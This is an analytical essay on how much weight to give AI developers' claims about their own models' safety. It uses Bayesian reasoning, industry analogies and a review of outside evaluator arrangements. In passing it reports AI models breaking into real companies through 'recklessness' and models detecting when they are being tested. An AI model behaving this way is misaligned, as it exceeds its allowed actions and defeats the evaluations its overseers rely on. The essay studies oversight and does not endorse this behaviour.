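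The facts a company admits deserve more trust than its interpretation of them. Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and not as evidence that the models had bad goals. The critic Nathan Calvin says the company later walked the letter back, in a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In its account of the four incidents, Anthropic also blamed the models' "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". A reader could have believed from the start that the attacks took place while reserving judgement about their cause.

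Some admissions also hurt the developer less than they seem to. A model that breaks into real companies embarrasses its developer but also shows how capable it is, and SC Media quotes the founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb warning AI vendors not to use such incidents for marketing and fundraising. Admitting the lapse in its bioweapon filters has no such benefit for Anthropic, so that admission is the better example of a statement against interest.

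Even a long series of admissions may be selective. Anthropic's August risk report reassured Mowshowitz only on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check from the report alone.

Actions that cost a company money can support its claims. When Calvin questioned what kind of company Anthropic was, Amodei listed costly decisions it had made, including strict biology filters, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, although he thought circumstances had partly forced several of the decisions. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos, which is better evidence that it believed its warning than the warning itself, but doesn't show that the warning was correct.

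### Weighing a claim with numbers

How far a statement should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often the developer would make it if one thing were true than if the opposite were. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio. For a capability threshold, the calculation is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if the model is above ÷ chance if it is below)

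Discounting a claim completely means assuming the developer would be equally likely to make it whether or not it was true (a likelihood ratio of 1). That assumption is probably wrong for most claims.

The percentages in the next table are assumptions chosen to show the method, not estimates of any company's honesty. The reader starts out thinking a model is 50% likely to be above the threshold.

| What the reader learns | How often, if the model is above | How often, if it is below | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is above |
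|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says "below threshold" | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 30% |
| Developer says "crossed" | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| Developer says "crossed", but often as a precaution | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Developer gives a vague public warning | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Developer says "below", and a high-access review upholds it | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

An example with 200 models, half of them above the threshold, shows where the 30% comes from. The developer wrongly reports 40 of the 100 models above the threshold as below it, and correctly reports 95 of the other 100 as below. So of the 135 models reported as below the threshold, 40 are actually above it, or about 30%.

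This developer wrongly reassures the public about two in five of its dangerous models. That is a terrible record, but its reassurances are still some evidence that a model is safe. Its admission that a model is dangerous is much stronger evidence, because a developer rarely accepts the burden of safeguards for a model that doesn't need them. Once the developer starts to say "crossed" whenever it can't rule out the danger, that word becomes weaker evidence, even though the policy may be more responsible. Vague warnings are very weak evidence, since a company would often give them anyway.

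The results depend most on how often the developer makes a claim when it is false. If the developer says "below" about only 10% of the models that are above the threshold, the probability that a model it calls "below" is actually above is about 10%, as low as with the outside review. If it does so for 80% of them, the probability is still 46% and the verdict is nearly useless. How often the developer makes a claim when it is true matters much less. Cutting that rate from 95% to 70% for "below" claims raises the probability only from 30% to 36%. The probability that a "crossed" verdict is correct falls from 92% to 67% when false alarms rise from 5% to 30%, but only to 86% if the developer admits to half as many real crossings.

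The starting probability matters about as much. A reader who began at 20% would end at about 10% after hearing "below", while one who began at 80% would end at 63%. Two readers can therefore trust a developer equally and disagree about its model. Evidence that doesn't come from the developer, such as how a rival's similar model did on the same outside test, is a good basis for the starting probability.

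The formula applies only once to claims based on the same tests, however often the developer repeats them. If a developer reports "below" in both a system card and a blog post from one set of tests, counting the reports as two pieces of evidence would wrongly lower the probability from 30% to 15%.

### Discounts measured in other industries

There are too few verdicts on AI models to measure how often developers get them wrong, but medicine has a much longer record. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less well with their results. This mismatch resembles the complaint that some AI developers published strong biology scores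 but then gave reassuring verdicts.

The 27% higher rate of favourable results in sponsored drug trials is a reason to discount sponsors' claims, but not to dismiss them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials give favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A drug with a favourable result is then 80% likely to work. Sponsored trials, with a 27% higher rate, would give favourable results about 64% of the time instead of 50%. If they do so for 90% of the drugs that work and 37% of the rest, a drug with a favourable result is still 71% likely to work. Part of the real difference may not reflect bias, because companies may choose to test drugs that already look promising.

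The right discount for a company's claims can grow over time, as it did with car makers. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new European cars emitted less than 10% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official laboratory tests in 2001, but roughly 40% more by the mid-2010s. Over those years, taxes and emissions targets came to depend on the official test. A reader who kept applying the 2001 discount would have greatly underestimated later emissions. The discount for AI developers' claims could grow in the same way as more obligations come to depend on their own tests.

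Volkswagen's diesel scandal was a more extreme case. In 2015 the company admitted that software in its cars detected the official emissions test and limited pollution only during the test. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models can also detect tests, but the developer may not have intended this and may be the one fooled.

A drug company wants its drug to look effective and a car maker wants its engine to look clean, so a reader knows which way to correct their claims. But AI developers have reasons to err in both directions, and subtracting a fixed percentage from everything they report would make their understatements worse. Road tests also give something close to a true value for checking a car maker's claims. There is no safe equivalent for biological weapons, so even a large collection of verdicts on AI models would be harder to mark right or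 wrong.

### Who may look, and who may publish

In the worked example, a high-access review that upholds the developer's "below" verdict cuts the probability that the verdict is wrong from 30% to 10%. A review that rejects the verdict raises that probability to 86%. Under the assumed figures, reviewers catch three quarters of wrong "below" verdicts and mistakenly reject about one in twenty correct ones.

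Readers benefit from that only if they hear about the rejection. If the developer can block publication and nobody knows that a review took place, readers' estimate stays at about 30%. If the developer can also edit the review, it might make a rejection look like support, so readers would have to trust favourable reviews less too.

In the autumn of 2026, developers and evaluators argued over who should control what evaluators publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. They worried that evaluators working in their offices might carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't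 accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

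A month earlier, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) had proposed terms for this kind of arrangement, in which evaluators work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. They also wanted the developer to explain any refusal to provide information. The table compares their proposal with two of Anthropic's new arrangements and the terms of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

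| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Who decides on publication | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed, published 5 November | Training and computing data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | METR reached its own conclusions | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose whether this mattered |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object in public |
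| SecureBio, at the first of Anthropic's three levels of access | What a narrow investigation requires | Anthropic must approve | Whatever it won't approve |
| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | The same as employees who assess similar risks | The evaluator | Sensitive information, narrowly defined; the evaluator says whether it affects the conclusions |

METR's study of research speed came out three weeks after the October announcement but under the looser redaction rule in the first row. Infobae reports that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. McCandlish, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, said METR had "complete independence" in reaching its conclusions, but he described the study as separate from the new programme. The study therefore doesn't show how well the October terms work.

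Some of METR's reviews also require more trust than others. On 20 October it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, which questioned the company's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic's argument is public, so readers can compare it with METR's objections. In November, by contrast, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted that redactions had prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Redactions needn't be that extensive. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

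Disclosing a redaction doesn't establish that the company had a good reason for it. METR wrote in its May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether withholding that evidence was appropriate. The right to object publicly, which METR gained in October, at least gives Anthropic a reason not to redact a finding merely because it is embarrassing.

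Readers most need a review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August report, because outsiders can test that subject least for themselves. SecureBio is checking the chapter, but it has the weakest publication rights of the reviewers and can't publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work, which may be reasonable for a first review. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. Until it does, silence from SecureBio would be hard to interpret.

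Assessors also need time to use their access. In the first assessment of this kind, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later had six days at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived. Charnock and colleagues would prefer continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a published response from the developer.

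The remaining condition concerns money. Anthropic says its evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR gets only free use of the companies' models. METR says it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it could probably afford to lose that benefit. Losing access altogether would hurt it more, because it couldn't do this work without the developers' permission.

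That dependence will last as long as developers choose who reviews them. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the developer still picks the auditor. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September also calls for independent checks but doesn't specify how they should work. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent evaluations, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

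### Outsiders have leanings too

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Readers can apply the same test to critics of AI developers, who also have interests.

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published safety tests of the other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, which a company has no commercial reason to say about a rival. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. However, each company knew the other was about to publish too, so both had a reason to be polite. The tests also measured how the models behaved, and a model that behaves well can still be capable of dangerous work.

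Security vendors such as AISLE gain when a rival's product looks ordinary. So does the head of Hugging Face, whose company hosts small, freely available models like those in AISLE's experiment. AISLE was open about the experiment's limits, including that it had often given the models hints, so their results were an upper bound on what they could do alone. Newport left out this caveat, although it mattered a good deal to his argument, and a reader of his article quoted it in response. He held Anthropic's claims to a stricter standard than claims about Anthropic.

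Safety organisations lean the other way, since donors may give more when AI looks dangerous. But METR also depends on good relations with developers, and its mistakes haven't all been alarmist, since its team underestimated how much AI research would speed up. When METR agrees with Anthropic that a risk is low, it gives up a more dramatic finding, but it also pleases the company that gives it access. Mowshowitz's leaning is easier to identify. He has written in thezvi that very rapid AI progress would be "likely to cause everyone to die", so his praise for Anthropic's risk reports is more informative than his predictable complaints that the company plays down danger.

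A critic's interests matter less when readers can check the argument. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions to the METR arrangement from security companies, which could gain from a larger market for outside testing. Most welcomed it, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Krell answered that those banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of procedure, while METR's six will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell may well want to sell audits, but readers can see that six is a small number without trusting him.
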